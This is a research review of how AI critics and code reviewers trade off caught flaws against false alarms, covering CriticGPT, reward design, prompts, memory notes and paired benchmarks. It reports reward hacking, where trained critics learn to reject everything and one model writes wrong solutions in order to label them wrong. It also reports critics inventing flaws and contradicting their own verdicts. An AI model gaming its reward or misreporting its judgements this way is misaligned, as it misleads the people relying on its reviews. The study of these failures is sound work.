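In the main experiment, people looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with up to eight critiques from the model. They objected to 54% of model-written summaries without help and 78% with it. Some of that increase could have been false alarms, because a person may accept a plausible critique of a good summary. To check, Saunders and colleagues used summaries that people had written to be misleading, usually with one planted flaw. Readers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. The summary writers judged 73% of the unaided critiques valid and 71% of the aided ones.

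The model helped people find more flaws with about the same precision, which is good evidence that the help was real. But every summary in the check was flawed, so the check could not measure how often the model led people to object to a sound summary. The increase was also largest for minor criticisms.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues moved from imitation to reinforcement learning, so people had to judge which critiques deserved a reward. They expected raters to struggle, because a rater may be unable to check an obscure claim about a program and may miss a serious bug that the critique leaves out.

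McAleese and colleagues solved this by having contractors insert bugs deliberately, which they called tampering. A contractor added a subtle bug to a program that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. To keep the bugs difficult, contractors checked that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this. The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one made from their own description of the bug. The contractor therefore knew of at least one real flaw before comparing the critiques.

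Contractors rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions:

- Did it point out the inserted bug?
- Did it miss any other clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain a nitpick?
- Did it contain a fake problem (a hallucinated flaw)?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, compared with the others?

Contractors were instructed to give higher overall ratings to accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques without nitpicks, so false claims counted against a critique. But contractors agreed with each other much more about whether a critique had caught the inserted bug than about other attributes, such as whether it contained nitpicks. The training data therefore probably rewarded catching bugs more clearly than it penalised spurious objections.

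A second model, the reward model, learned to predict the contractors' overall rankings. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

### A search with an adjustable threshold

McAleese and colleagues also added a search that runs each time the critic is used, called Force Sampling Beam Search. The search makes the critic start by quoting a passage from the answer, so it has to comment on something. It samples four versions of the critique, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and makes the critic extend each of them with another quotation and comment. Four rounds of this produce 28 critiques of different lengths. The search returns the one with the highest value of

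$$\text{reward-model score} + \text{length modifier} \times \text{number of highlights}$$

where a highlight is a quoted passage with its comment. The length modifier is in effect a bonus for each claim. A longer critique wins only if each additional comment lowers the reward-model score by less than the modifier, on average. Raising the modifier makes the critic include weaker claims, with no need to retrain it. The four settings that McAleese and colleagues tried gave averages of two, three, four and five comments.

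"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" plots the trade-off of longer critiques as a curve, with comprehensiveness on one axis and avoidance of hallucinated bugs and nitpicks on the other. The curve looks like an ROC curve, but its axes show how often one critic beat another in contractors' ratings, and every program in the test had a known bug. The curve therefore does not give a false-alarm rate on sound code.

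One published sample contains both kinds of comment. The task was to open files only if they were inside a particular folder. CriticGPT correctly identified that the program checked only the start of the file's path, so a file in a similarly named folder would pass. It also criticized the program for opening files only for reading, although the task did not mention writing. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critic overstated the severity of its other objections to this program.

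Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments produced critiques with fewer spurious claims than the model alone did at a similar level of comprehensiveness. Changing the model's threshold could not produce that improvement, so the contractors must have added some ability to tell good objections from bad ones. Their critiques still contained more spurious claims than those of contractors who worked without the model.

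McAleese and colleagues do not know which point on the curve is best for training other models. Finding out would require a separate round of data collection and training for each point, which they considered too expensive.

The check of "flawless" ChatGPT answers, which turned up hundreds of errors, used CriticGPT without the search. Most of the answers were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique rated only 6% of them similarly poorly.

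The gap between 24% and 6% suggests that the critic found flaws people had overlooked, but it may exaggerate the benefit. The 24% covers only answers the critic objected to, while the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. OpenAI also notes that hallucinated problems sometimes lead trainers to make labelling mistakes, so a few downgrades may have been wrong. About three-quarters of the objections did not lead to a substantial downgrade, so most were false, minor or unconvincing to the reviewer.

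### When most of the training work is flawed

Most of the programs in CriticGPT's training data had a bug. McAleese and colleagues say a "large majority" had been tampered with, but their token counts imply a smaller majority, with about 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 unmodified ones. Some of the unmodified answers would have had bugs of their own. A critic trained on such data might learn to expect a flaw in everything.

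Signal detection theory predicts this even when the reward treats both kinds of error equally. Suppose a critic earns 1 point for a right verdict and nothing for a wrong one. It does best to object whenever the work is more likely flawed than sound. If 75% of the training items are flawed, the critic should object unless the evidence for soundness is at least three to one. Its best criterion is then *c* = −ln(3)/*d'*, which gives these rates:

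| Sensitivity *d'* | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 33% |
| 1 | 95% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 97% |

A perceptive critic would still pass most sound work. A weak one could hardly do better than to object to everything.

Nobody seems to have tested this directly on CriticGPT. McAleese and colleagues trained a version without tampered programs, and it did much worse in automated evaluations, but they reported no false-alarm rate for it. Leaving out those programs also removed the known bugs that helped raters agree.

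In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a critic to judge mathematical solutions right or wrong. When about 75% of the training solutions were wrong, the critic quickly drifted towards calling every solution wrong. The researchers called this "reward hacking", meaning that a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. The problem went away when they trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

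Bottman and Oblomkov ran a more extreme version with a small coding model. The model had to either call each program correct or call it buggy and give an input that made it fail. An automatic checker then ran the program on that input. The model called 80% of correct programs correct before reinforcement learning, and 0% after 30 steps of training on buggy programs alone. This result comes from a single run.

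A smaller imbalance can do less damage. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to judge solutions. When they sampled the training solutions at random, most were incorrect, and the model's verdicts were right 74.9% of the time on a balanced test. Training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions raised this to 78.6%. Keeping the unbalanced data but giving a larger reward for correct verdicts on the rarer kind of solution gave 77.4%.

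In another experiment, the model created the imbalance itself. It wrote the solutions it would later judge, but it earned rewards only for its verdicts. It learned to write wrong solutions, which is easy, and then to label everything wrong.

These models were all small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and their verdicts were simpler than CriticGPT's written comments. Within those limits, there is strong evidence that unbalanced training data moves a critic's threshold for objecting. Balanced data is a better default but may not be enough, because a critic that has learned to expect flaws in half of all work will still object too readily if only a tenth of the work it reviews is flawed.

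### Why reinforcement learning made CriticGPT more cautious

CriticGPT's results complicate this account. The version with reinforcement learning but no search was less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT on bugs people had found in ChatGPT's code, but it also made fewer spurious claims. McAleese and colleagues think this happened partly because training made the critic more conservative, and partly because they trained it with less computing power than OpenAI used for ChatGPT. The critic also learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

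A fairer comparison is with a version of ChatGPT trained with a similar amount of computing power. CriticGPT beat this version on both precision and the share of problems caught. So the training improved the critic's sensitivity and also made it more selective than the full ChatGPT. The search then lowered the critic's threshold again to recover some of the missing comprehensiveness.

The way contractors compared critiques may explain why the flawed programs did not produce a critic that objected to everything. All four critiques in a comparison were about the same program, so a critic had to identify the bug and gained little from merely guessing that there was one. A critique that identified only the real bug could also beat one that added an invented bug, provided the rater noticed.

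Some critics start out far too lenient. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trains a model that comments on its own reasoning as it goes, and reports a case in which critiques marked only 4% of answers as wrong when 27% were wrong. This model needed to object more, and adding a reward for accurate critiques raised the share of wrong answers it caught from 21.2% to 42.6%.

### Rewards that count both kinds of error

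Since 2025, several groups have measured how a critic's reward affects its verdicts on sound and flawed work separately. The simplest experiment changes what each right verdict earns. Yang, Wang and colleagues paid 0.8 for correctly rejecting a wrong solution and 0.6 for correctly passing a right one. An uncertain critic should then object when the chance of an error exceeds 0.6/(0.8 + 0.6), or 43%, instead of 50%. The trained critic did become readier to object. It passed fewer of the right solutions, and a larger share of those it passed were right. Swapping the two payments had the opposite effect. (They count a pass as the positive verdict, so they describe the first result as higher precision and lower recall.)

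Bottman and Oblomkov changed the rewards much more. They gave the model a fixed reward whenever it called a program correct, and a different reward for a counterexample that the checker confirmed. When the reward for a confirmed counterexample was just under three times the reward for calling a program correct, two small coding models accepted 79% and 78% of correct programs after 100 training steps, about the same as before training. When it was just over four times as large, they accepted 45% and 52%.

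The checker never accepted a counterexample to a correct program, so false alarms received no reward in either case. They rose because the higher reward made guessing worthwhile when the model was uncertain. With the models' initial success rate of about 70% at finding counterexamples, attempting one had the higher expected reward whenever the chance of a bug exceeded a third. Bottman and Oblomkov also measured how the effect spreads during training. An update that makes the model more likely to call one buggy program buggy also makes it more likely to call correct programs buggy, because it has not fully learned to tell them apart.

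Rewarding counterexamples too little caused the reverse problem. When the average reward for attempting one was slightly below the fixed reward for answering "correct", the models learned to call nearly every program correct and flagged at most 3% of buggy ones. The same training method can therefore produce a critic that objects to half of all correct programs or one that almost never objects, depending on the ratio between these two rewards.

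Other rewards depend on what happens after the critique. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, had one model solve mathematics problems, a critic comment on each solution, and the first model revise it. They tried three rewards for the critic:

| Reward | What the critic earns | Effect on the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct revision | 1 if the revised solution is right, otherwise 0 | Conservative |
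| Improvement | 1 for a repair, −1 for spoiling a right solution, otherwise 0 | Conservative |
| Correction | 1 for a repair, 0.2 if a right solution stays right, otherwise 0 | Aggressive |

The first two rewards create the same incentive because they differ only by whether the original solution was right, which the critic cannot change. Most of the original solutions were probably right, since a model of the same size scored 66% on these problems without a critic. That may be why leaving solutions alone was an attractive strategy.

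The correction reward is five times as large for repairing a wrong solution as for keeping a right one. If an objection is as likely to repair a wrong solution as to spoil a right one, the critic gets more reward on average by objecting whenever the chance of an error exceeds one in six. The critic prompted more repairs but did not reduce the number of right solutions that became wrong. With all three rewards, its verdicts improved on one kind of solution and got worse on the other.

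*ReCrit* (2026) penalizes spoiling sound work much more heavily. Repairing a wrong solution scores 1.0, keeping a right one scores 0.6, leaving a wrong one wrong scores −0.1, and turning a right one wrong scores −1.0. Under the same assumption about repairs and spoiled solutions, the chance of an error at which objecting breaks even rises from 17% to 59%.

Some rewards can favor needless objections. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a critique by how often a judge model prefers the revised answer to the original, with a tie counting as half. If the original is already sound, a critique that leads to no improvement scores about 0.5, while one that prompts a more appealing rewrite can score up to 1. Such rewrites seem easy to produce, since GPT-4 preferred the new version about 73% of the time when models revised their own answers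 without a critic. Many of these revisions may have been real improvements, but the reward does not require the critic to have found a real flaw.

Training a model to fix programs can also leave false alarms unpenalized. The usual reward depends only on how the returned program performs on a set of tests, so a needless edit doesn't lower the reward if the tests still pass. *PreciseCoder* (2026) reports that this reward raised pass rates but taught models to treat correct code as buggy. When the reward also depended on whether each edit was necessary, the models made more precise changes and passed about as many tests.

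Xi and colleagues got the best results in their experiments by rewarding the critic's verdict before rewarding the revision. In the first stage, they rewarded the critic only for correctly judging whether a solution was right, and its verdicts improved on both right and wrong solutions. The second stage added a reward for a correct revision and kept a smaller one for the verdict. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the share of correct verdicts rose from 66.5% before reinforcement learning to 78.7% after the first stage and 82.8% after the second. When the second stage omitted the verdict reward and an associated constraint, the share was 77.7%.

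Rewarding a critic for its verdict still leaves its reasons unchecked. As Yang, Wang and colleagues point out, guessing between right and wrong succeeds half the time, so many critiques reach the right verdict through faulty steps. A verifier can earn full reward for rejecting a flawed proof even if it invents the issues it lists.

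## How instructions and surrounding text move a critic's threshold

Training sets a critic's starting threshold, but what the critic reads alongside the work can shift it. In several experiments, researchers kept the model and the work the same and changed only the instructions, an attached account of how the work was done, or a note from an earlier conversation. Some critics then objected to sound work far more often, in one case to 60% of it instead of 1%.

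### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five language models whether short Python programs did what a written description required. They used more than 700 tasks from three public collections. Each task had a correct program and a buggy one, so they could count both false alarms and misses. The models judged the code by reading it, without running tests.

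Each model judged every program under three prompts. The first required only a yes-or-no verdict, and the second required a verdict followed by a short explanation. The third required a verdict and, if it was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

GPT-4o's verdicts changed the most. On the 164 tasks in HumanEval, one of the three collections, it rejected 43 correct programs when it gave only a verdict, 96 when it also had to explain, and 120 when it also had to supply a fix. The number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 4 to 0. On MBPP, a larger collection, the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451, out of about 510, while the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 19 to 0.

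The published rates are enough to calculate *d'* and *c* for all five models. A hit rate of 100% has no finite *z* value, so the table uses the standard log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. Each cell lists the HumanEval results for the three prompts in order, from the verdict alone to the verdict with an explanation and a fix.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | *d'* | *c* |
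|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26%, 59%, 73% | 2%, 0%, 0% | 2.6, 2.5, 2.1 | −0.6, −1.5, −1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26%, 34%, 36% | 2%, 1%, 1% | 2.6, 2.6, 2.7 | −0.6, −0.9, −1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26%, 23%, 34% | 9%, 7%, 5% | 2.0, 2.2, 2.0 | −0.4, −0.4, −0.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36%, 31%, 49% | 7%, 15%, 5% | 1.8, 1.5, 1.7 | −0.6, −0.3, −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57%, 87%, 84% | 17%, 7%, 6% | 0.8, 0.4, 0.5 | −0.6, −1.3, −1.3 |

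GPT-4o's sensitivity seems to fall under the third prompt, but this is probably a ceiling effect. Once GPT-4o rejected every buggy program, its corrected hit rate was capped at 164.5/165, or 99.7%, so any further rise in false alarms had to lower *d'*. If its true sensitivity had stayed at 2.55, it would have accepted about 0.1 buggy programs on average under the third prompt, so the observed count of zero is no evidence that it became worse at telling buggy code from correct code.

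Claude's results are easier to interpret because it still missed a few bugs under every prompt. Its *d'* barely changed while its *c* fell from −0.6 to −1.0, as one would expect if only the threshold had moved.

Not every model followed this pattern. Mistral became less ready to object when asked for an explanation, and more ready only when asked for a fix. Llama's sensitivity may really have fallen, although 164 pairs are too few to be sure. When Jin and Chen also used the third prompt as the baseline for a filter that tests proposed fixes, Gemini's false-alarm rate was 25%, no higher than with a verdict alone. GPT-4o's was 71%, again a large increase.

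Jin and Chen suggest that the longer prompts lead models to audit the code more deeply. This is hard to reconcile with the order of the answer, because both longer prompts asked for the verdict first. If the models followed the instructions, they gave the verdict before writing any explanation or fix, so the request itself must have changed it. Perhaps models take a request for a fix as a sign that the code is broken, since people seldom ask for a fix to code that works.

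An earlier study by the same researchers supports the direction of the effect but not its exact size. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) tested three models on correct programs only. GPT-4o rejected 48% of the HumanEval programs when it gave only a verdict and 89% when it also had to explain its verdict and fix the code. The 48% rate is almost twice the 26% they later found for the same model on HumanEval. A change in the model or in the prompt's wording could explain the difference, and either would mean that no single false-alarm rate describes GPT-4o as a code reviewer.

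The 2025 study also shows that a longer prompt need not raise false alarms. One alternative prompt told the model to summarise what the program should do, describe what the code actually does, and then compare the two. With this prompt, GPT-4o rejected only 15% of the correct HumanEval programs. The benefit was much smaller on MBPP, where GPT-4o's rejections fell from 36% to 31% and Gemini's rose slightly. Because the test included no buggy programs, it cannot show whether the better result came from higher sensitivity or from a general readiness to accept code.

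Some of the rejections that Jin and Chen count as false alarms may be reasonable. They treat each collection's reference program as correct, but a one-sentence description can have several sensible readings, and a model might reject a program that follows a different reading from its own. This could inflate the false-alarm rate under every prompt, but it would not explain why GPT-4o rejected so many more of the same programs when the prompt changed.

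### What the false objections were about

Jin and Chen sorted the reasons that models gave for 4,190 rejections of correct code. Four kinds of reason account for 87% of them:

| Stated reason | Share of false rejections |
|---|---|
| The program's logic is wrong, often with no example of an input that fails | 48.2% |
| The program breaks a requirement that the description does not contain | 14.1% |
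| The program mishandles a boundary, such as using "less than" for "at most" | 13.2% |
| The program does something else, because the model misread the description | 11.7% |

Complaints about style, speed and numerical precision were rare. In the terms of the medical comparison, these critics mostly hallucinated flaws and invented requirements instead of reporting nitpicks. This is partly because the models were asked whether the code met the requirement, and the third prompt told them to ignore indentation errors and missing type hints. A reviewer commenting freely on a large code base would probably report more nitpicks.

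Jin and Chen checked whether the explanation named the right kind of bug, to see how many correct rejections were accidental. For GPT-4o on HumanEval, the explanation was right about this 59% of the time. It nearly always described the right symptom, but the symptom was often just "incorrect output", which a critic could guess.

The 59% probably understates how often GPT-4o found the bug, because the categories are hard to apply. In one published example, a program should keep removing digits from a number until none are left, but it stops when the number reaches 12. The model pointed to that stopping condition, but its explanation counted as a mismatch because it described the bug as missing logic, while the official label was a wrong value.

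Some rejections contradicted their own explanations. In 93% of its 61 contradictory answers, GPT-4o rejected a program that its explanation described as correct. When Gemini contradicted itself, it usually accepted a program and then described a fault in it. A reader who sees only the verdict would miss these contradictions.

### An account of checking that makes the critic more suspicious

An AI system's answer often comes with an account of how the system produced it. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, more detailed accounts raised critics' false alarms from 39% to 60%. The critics still caught nearly every error, so the added detail did not appear to make them too trusting.

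Those figures come from half of the experiment's 4,551 usable judgements by five models. In each task, a user asked for a restaurant that met several requirements, such as good food, good service and a low price. The critic saw four candidates, several review excerpts and the assistant's recommendation. It also saw one of four accounts:

- no account;
- a four-step summary, ending in the choice of the best match;
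- a longer version that went through every requirement and declared each one satisfied;
- the longer version with an additional claim to have double-checked one requirement, which was false whenever the recommendation was wrong.

None of the accounts contained new evidence. The rise in false alarms does not seem to depend on length alone, because the fourth account was the longest but produced no more false alarms overall than the third.

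Chen and colleagues also varied whether the excerpts were labeled by restaurant. Without these labels, a critic that read a complaint about an $80 meal could not tell whether it concerned the recommended restaurant. The table shows how often each of the three more susceptible models rejected correct recommendations.

| Model | No labels, no account | No labels, fullest account | Labels, no account | Labels, fullest account |
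|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Without labels, the false-alarm rates of the other two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, rose by only about ten percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in an experiment of this size. These two models differ from the other three in developer, size and training, so the experiment cannot show why their rates changed less.

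About 60% of the false alarms in the unlabelled half cited the missing labels. Many of these objections were sensible. Chen and colleagues had told the critics to verify claims against the evidence, and the critics could not tell which restaurant the evidence was about. With the labels added, this complaint disappeared.

However, the missing labels probably caused fewer than 60% of the false alarms, since adding labels cut the total by 42%, from 592 to 342. Meanwhile, rejections because no review positively confirmed some requirement rose from about 65 to about 165. Many critics that could no longer cite missing labels seem to have rejected the same recommendation for another reason. A critic's stated reason for an objection is therefore only a rough guide to what would remove the objection.

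Critics persistently treated "not proven" as "wrong". Chen and colleagues suggest that longer accounts make this worse because they contain more claims for the critic to confirm. MiniMax and Qwen rejected accounts for this reason more often as the accounts grew longer, even when every excerpt was labeled.

Confidence scores would help filter out these errors for some critics, but not for Qwen, which had the most false alarms. On a scale from 0 to 100, Qwen's self-reported confidence averaged 94.4 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Gemma's averages were 75.6 and 91.3, so a team could send Gemma's less confident rejections to a person.

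The errors in this experiment were always visible. A confident account might still lead a critic to overlook an error that is hard to find.

### How many false alarms a caught error is worth

The detailed accounts did reduce missed errors in the unlabelled half, from 1.4% when the critics saw no account to none when they saw a detailed one. Whether this justifies the extra false alarms depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

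Suppose a change lowers the miss rate by Δ*m* and raises the false-alarm rate by Δ*f*, and a share *p* of the work is flawed. The change reduces the total cost when

$$\frac{\text{cost of a miss}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}} > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\Delta f}{\Delta m}$$

When half of the work is flawed, as in the experiment, the right-hand side is 21/1.4, or 15. Chen and colleagues conclude that the detailed account is worthwhile only if a missed error is more than about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

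GPT-4o's change on HumanEval gives a similar figure. Asking for an explanation and a fix added 77 false alarms and prevented 4 misses, so a miss would have to cost about 19 false alarms. Both figures grow quickly when less of the work is flawed:

| Share of work flawed | Break-even for a detailed account | Break-even for GPT-4o's longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 19 |
| 10% | 135 | 173 |
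| 1% | about 1,500 | about 1,900 |

These ratios are very uncertain because both rest on about four misses. Chen and colleagues' 1.4% corresponds to 4 missed errors in 285 judgements, and chance could easily have produced 2 or 8, which would double or halve the ratio. The dependence on the base rate is much more certain because it follows from arithmetic. A prompt that offers a good trade-off in a test where half the items are flawed can offer a very bad one on work that is nearly always sound.

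Some misses do more harm than 1,500 false alarms. If each false alarm takes a developer five minutes, missing a security hole in a payment system might well be that harmful, but missing a misaligned button would not be.

### Notes left over from earlier conversations

Many assistants now keep notes about their users and load them at the start of each new conversation. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such notes change how a model judges later work. In the part on over-criticism, a user described a setback, such as a failed exam, caused by feedback that had let errors through, and complained of being reassured instead of corrected. The model then wrote itself a note. One such note said to "Prioritize finding what's wrong over acknowledging what's right."

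In a fresh session, the model read the note and reviewed something else by the same user. Liang and colleagues tested five Claude models on 40 short arguments that two models had independently judged sound. Without a note, the Claude models claimed to find a flaw in at most 4% of the arguments. With a note, the rate rose from about 1% to 60% for Opus 4.7, and reached 65% for Sonnet 5, 54% for Fable 5 and 46% for Opus 4.8.

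All five models also gave lower grades to fully correct proofs from mathematical olympiads. Human graders had given one of these proofs full marks. Sonnet 4.6 never marked it down in ten attempts without a note, but marked it down with six of ten notes.

Opus 4.7 was tested in both this study and the restaurant experiment. Detailed accounts barely affected it, but notes moved its false-alarm rate by about 60 percentage points. A critic that is barely affected by one kind of surrounding text may therefore be strongly affected by another. One plausible reason is that the accounts contain only claims about the work, whereas many of the notes contain explicit instructions on how to judge it.

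The same method could also make models too lenient. Notes from users who had asked for kindness after bad news led Opus 4.7 to miss the error in 22% of wrong mathematical solutions, up from 16%. One note, from a student who had failed an exam and wanted comfort, led the model to confirm that 66/1326 equals 12/221, when the correct answer is 11/221.

The critic's threshold appears to move in both directions, but the study cannot confirm this. Liang and colleagues report only the effects of the harsh notes on sound work and of the kind notes on flawed work. They would need to test each type of note on both sound and flawed work to distinguish a change in threshold from a change in sensitivity.

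Some of the objections may also be nitpicks that the notes made more prominent. In one example, a user argued for a business strategy that would serve both existing and new customers. Without a note, Opus 4.7 called the evidence vague but the argument reasonable overall. With a note, it called the central proposal vague "to the point of being unfalsifiable" and accused the user of attacking a straw man. Vagueness came up in both reviews, and the note mainly changed how much it mattered. The straw man accusation was a reversal, because without the note Opus 4.7 had praised the same passage for rejecting a false choice.

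The strength of the effect varies by model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 moved in the same direction on sound arguments and proofs, but only slightly. It also wrote narrower notes in another part of the study, so it may be less likely to turn a single request into a standing rule. Liang and colleagues designed their tasks to expose the problem, so the percentages do not estimate how often it happens to real users.

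### Trying to move the threshold on purpose

A developer can also try to move a critic's threshold deliberately, by asking it to be stricter or more lenient. Trębacz and colleagues found that they could do this by changing their code reviewer's guidelines. But when Cacioli tested small models on factual questions, prompts that encouraged bold or cautious answering did not shift the threshold in graded steps. The cautious prompt made one model refuse about 11% of the questions and another 8%, and it also reduced their sensitivity. Answering questions is a different task from criticism, but the result is a reason to measure an instruction's effect before relying on it.

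A developer can also change a model's temperature without retraining it. In Cacioli's tests, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved the criterion, but it also increased the area under the ROC curve by 0.07 to 0.15, even though the models became less accurate, in one case falling from 59% to 34%. The area increased because higher temperatures spread out the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers, which made right answers easier to separate from wrong ones by probability.

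For a critic that chooses between just two words, "accept" and "reject", the effect of temperature follows from its definition. If the critic rejects an item with probability *p* at a temperature of 1, then at temperature *T* the odds of rejection become

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/T}$$

so a higher temperature brings every probability closer to one half. Suppose the critic rejects each flawed item with probability 90% and each sound item with probability 30%. At a temperature of 2, these become 75% and 40%. The critic now raises more false alarms and catches fewer flaws, and its *d'* falls from about 1.8 to 0.9. Temperature is therefore a poor way to adjust this kind of critic's threshold.

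### Changing the model's internals

Dong and colleagues adjusted models' activations to change how readily the models act. To compare criteria across models, they first wrote questions for which the amount of evidence could be computed. One question describes a very dry room and asks whether using a humidifier would be wise. A rule scores how much closer the action would bring the room to normal, and the right answer is yes if the score is positive and no if it is negative. A model's criterion is the score at which it is equally likely to say yes or no, on a scale with the same zero for every model.

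Of the 21 models whose criterion could be measured well, 18 were too reluctant to say yes. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had criteria on opposite sides of zero, one too reluctant to act and the other too ready. An update can therefore move a model's threshold even if its size does not change.

Dong and colleagues shifted the criterion by finding a direction in the model's internal activations that separated its yes answers from its no answers, then adding a multiple of that direction while the model was running. On a separate test of tool use, one Mistral model went from calling a tool in 37% of cases to calling one in 55%. Accuracy fell by three percentage points because the model also called the tool more often when it should not have.

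When models were trained to imitate their own adjusted copies, the shift carried over to six other tests. The models became readier to act in all 23 combinations of model and test that could be scored. Balanced accuracy rose by up to six percentage points where a model had been too reluctant. It usually fell or stayed about the same where the model had already been too ready, and one model lost about ten points on one test.

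The same approach could probably move a critic's threshold, but Dong and colleagues did not test critics. The shift worked less well on some models, and on one 27-billion-parameter model the chosen direction had no more effect than random directions of the same size.

A model can say no too often because it requires a lot of evidence or because it favours the word "no". To separate these causes, Dong and colleagues reversed some questions, asking for example whether using the tool would be a mistake. In four of 16 models, the apparent reluctance to act was almost entirely a preference for "no". The other 12 remained reluctant after the researchers removed this preference.

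This matters for code reviewers because Jin and Chen asked whether the code satisfied the requirement, so answering "no" always meant objecting. A preference for that word could account for part of the reviewers' high false-alarm rates. An evaluator could check by also asking whether the program contains a bug. If a critic answers "no" to both questions about the same correct program, at least one answer does not reflect the code. A fixed preference for "no" could not by itself explain why GPT-4o's rejections nearly tripled as the prompt grew, since the question and the meaning of "no" stayed the same.

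### When flaws become rare

People's judgments also depend on how often they have recently seen a problem. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), Levari and colleagues showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue. The same thing happened when people judged whether faces were threatening or research proposals were unethical. A critic that behaved like this would lower its threshold as the work improved, and so keep finding flaws.

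In visual search, people make the opposite error: they miss a target hidden among other objects more often when it is rare. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, recounted in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport security officers make the same error.

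At least part of this effect seems to come from a change in threshold. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the effect. Only one made people find more of the rare targets. It inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly. People also raised more false alarms, as they would with a lower threshold.

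People give up the search sooner when targets are rare, as *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* confirms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention.

The two human effects may differ because the tasks do. Levari's participants saw each dot plainly but had to decide where a vague category ended, and they could use the other dots for comparison. In visual search, the category is clear but the target is hard to find, so searchers who expect to find nothing have reason to stop early. Code review involves both problems, since a reviewer has to find possible flaws and then decide which are serious enough to report.

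Only the searchers shift their threshold in the direction that improves accuracy. A critic with a *d'* of 2 makes the fewest errors with a criterion of 0 when half of the work is flawed, but about +2.3 when 1% is. At +2.3, however, it would miss 90% of the flaws. Someone who cares more about misses than false alarms would want a lower threshold, but still not one that falls as flaws become rarer.

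It seems to be unknown whether either effect occurs in language models. Neither Jin and Chen nor Chen and colleagues varied the share of flawed work, which was always about half. A critic that reviews each item in a separate conversation has no recent items to compare it with, so it could show either effect only if training or stored notes had taught it what to expect. The risk is greater for a critic that works through hundreds of items in one conversation.

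An evaluator could test this fairly easily by giving one copy of a critic a long series of programs in a single conversation and gradually reducing the share with bugs from 50% to 5%. A second copy would review a series in which the share stayed at 50%. Both series would contain the same borderline programs at the same points. If the first copy objected to more of the late borderline programs than the second, its concept of a flaw would have widened, as happened with the people judging dots. If it objected to fewer of them and missed more real bugs, it would be behaving like the people searching for rare targets.

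## Measuring a critic, and how common over-criticism is

If every item in a test is flawed, a critic that objects to everything gets the same full marks as one that catches every flaw and never raises a false alarm. OpenAI's comparison of CriticGPT with other critics had this weakness, because every program in it had a known bug. A test made only of sound items has the opposite weakness, since a critic that never objects would get full marks.

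### Testing each item in a sound and a flawed version

Adding some unrelated items without flaws helps, but they may differ from the flawed items in other ways. If they happen to be shorter, a critic that tends to flag long answers will appear to be good at detecting flaws. A paired test avoids this by using two versions of every item that differ only in the flaw.

In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) gave 11 language models 400 such pairs without telling them to look for flaws. Each item contains a request for a recommendation, the user's history and a list of options. In one pair, a user wants brunch on a Sunday. In the sound version, the user asks whether a particular restaurant will be open at 10 a.m. In the flawed version, the user says the restaurant is closed on Sundays and asks for an alternative, although the listed hours show that it is open.

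The published totals are enough to work out what happened in all 4,400 pairs of responses:

| | Objected to the flawed version | Passed the flawed version |
|---|---|---|
| **Objected to the sound version** | 18 | 6 |
| **Passed the sound version** | 2,158 | 2,218 |

The models objected to only the flawed version in 2,158 pairs and to only the sound version in 6. These counts would be about equal if the objections had nothing to do with the flaws, so the objections clearly depend on them. But the models also passed both versions in half of the pairs. Overall they caught 49.45% of flawed requests and wrongly faulted 0.55% of sound ones. This gives a *d'* of about 2.5 and a *c* of about +1.3, which means the models can detect many of the flaws but are strongly biased against objecting.

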